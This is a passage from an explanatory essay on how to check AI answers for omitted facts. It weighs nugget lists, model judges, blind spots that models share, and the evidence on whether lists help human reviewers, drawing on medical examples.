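NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours to write a list of nuggets from scratch. If a pharmacy service answers the same question about simvastatin 1,000 times a year, that comes to nine seconds per answer, plus the time to keep the list up to date. If a question comes up only once, an expert could probably answer it without AI in less than 2.5 hours.

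If a question recurs, the overseer can also give the answering model the list of facts and tell it to include every one. Researchers who compare systems have to keep their lists secret, but a pharmacy that wants complete answers does not. The check would then confirm that the model followed its instructions, but it would no longer indicate whether the model might leave out something nobody had listed.

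Many tasks fall in between, with new details each time but the same kinds of required facts. For example, every consultation note should record drug allergies, and every contract summary should give the notice period. A reusable list can include the question "Which medicines must the patient not take with this one?" for any drug. But without the correct answer for that drug, a judge can tell only whether the text names some medicines, not whether it leaves one out.

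If a source contains the required facts, a model can write a new list of them each time. Fox and colleagues tested this on consultations for which people had already written out the facts. Working from the transcript alone, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts. That count covers only the 27 of 30 attempts that passed the team's own quality check. A list drawn only from the transcript will also miss any warning that should have been given during the consultation but wasn't.

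Results are much worse when the judge has to work out what an answer needs from general knowledge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of answers to patients' questions. One set had 540 answers in which clinicians had marked harmful omissions, and the other had 1,281 HealthBench conversations. The probability that a judge would rate a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

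Lists written by the models did not help. On the first set, judges that used them scored 0.50 or 0.51. GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer with these lists, but only because it flagged nearly every answer.

When a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one case where they differed, the clinician flagged missing advice about avoiding weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. An overseer who looked up only what the model flagged would have missed the clinician's concern. The three models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better, but an overseer facing a novel question has no reference list to test them against.

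### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

Suppose a model leaves the clarithromycin warning out of its answer because it does not connect the two drugs. If the same model writes the nugget list, it will probably leave the warning out of that too, and the answer will get full marks. Having another company's model write the list helps only if the two models overlook different things.

Ismail and colleagues' results suggest that models often overlook the same criteria. The study's five cases had 108 criteria that clinicians considered critical. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 each met 32.4% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 met 41.7%. If the three models had failed independently, all three would have missed about 27% of the criteria, but the actual share was 51%.

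One of the shared failures concerned a woman with pre-eclampsia and severe asthma. Labetalol is a standard drug for the high blood pressure that pre-eclampsia causes, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The experts wanted the answer to call it a relative contraindication, meaning that doctors must weigh the benefit against the risk. All three models ruled it out entirely. A list written by any of them could easily have had the same fault, and would then have penalised an answer that got this point right.

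The 51% figure overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. Ismail and colleagues kept only cases on which the three models did poorly, and the pre-eclampsia case accounts for 33 of the 55 shared failures. Without it, the models shared 22 failures on 70 criteria, or 31%. Some criteria are also harder than others, which makes models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. The cause makes little difference to an overseer, because a second model would still have missed many of the same facts.

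The same study supports having people choose the facts and models match them. The three models met fewer than half of the critical criteria in their own answers, but when they judged answers against the experts' list, they agreed with the experts on more than nine verdicts in ten. So a model can detect that a fact is missing once someone has listed it, even if the model would have left it out of its own answer.

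A human list has blind spots too, since pharmacists trained in the same way may forget the same interaction. But a person and a model are more likely to forget different things than two similar models are. An overseer could have a person write the list first and then ask a model what is missing, which would avoid most of the anchoring and still use the model's knowledge.

### Do lists help human reviewers?

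No published trial appears to have tested whether a nugget list or rubric helps people find omissions in AI answers. The closest studies either test model judges or have people check answers without comparing the results to those of reviewers who had no list.

Even for model judges, checklists do not always help. In examples from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), a checklist moved two models' scores closer to people's scores and a third model's scores further away.

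Fox and colleagues had a physician review ten notes on which their list-based judge and the best general judge disagreed. Without knowing which judge had said what, the physician sided with the list-based one all ten times. This suggests that its flags were reasonable, but the physician was one of the paper's authors, and the test did not measure whether the flags would have helped a reviewer. The team also did not measure how well people find omissions unaided, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, so a list might help reviewers catch many more.

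A nugget list could also do harm. The students who saw a fault tree with missing branches paid too little attention to the missing causes, and a reviewer with a list of eight facts might stop looking for a ninth. A useful trial would therefore test answers that omit facts on the list and answers that omit equally serious facts not on it. It would randomly give reviewers the answer alone, the answer with the full list, or the answer with only the facts a judge had flagged, and would record how long they took and how many complete answers they rejected. If the list helped reviewers catch omissions of listed facts but made them miss more of the others, its overall value would depend on how complete it was.
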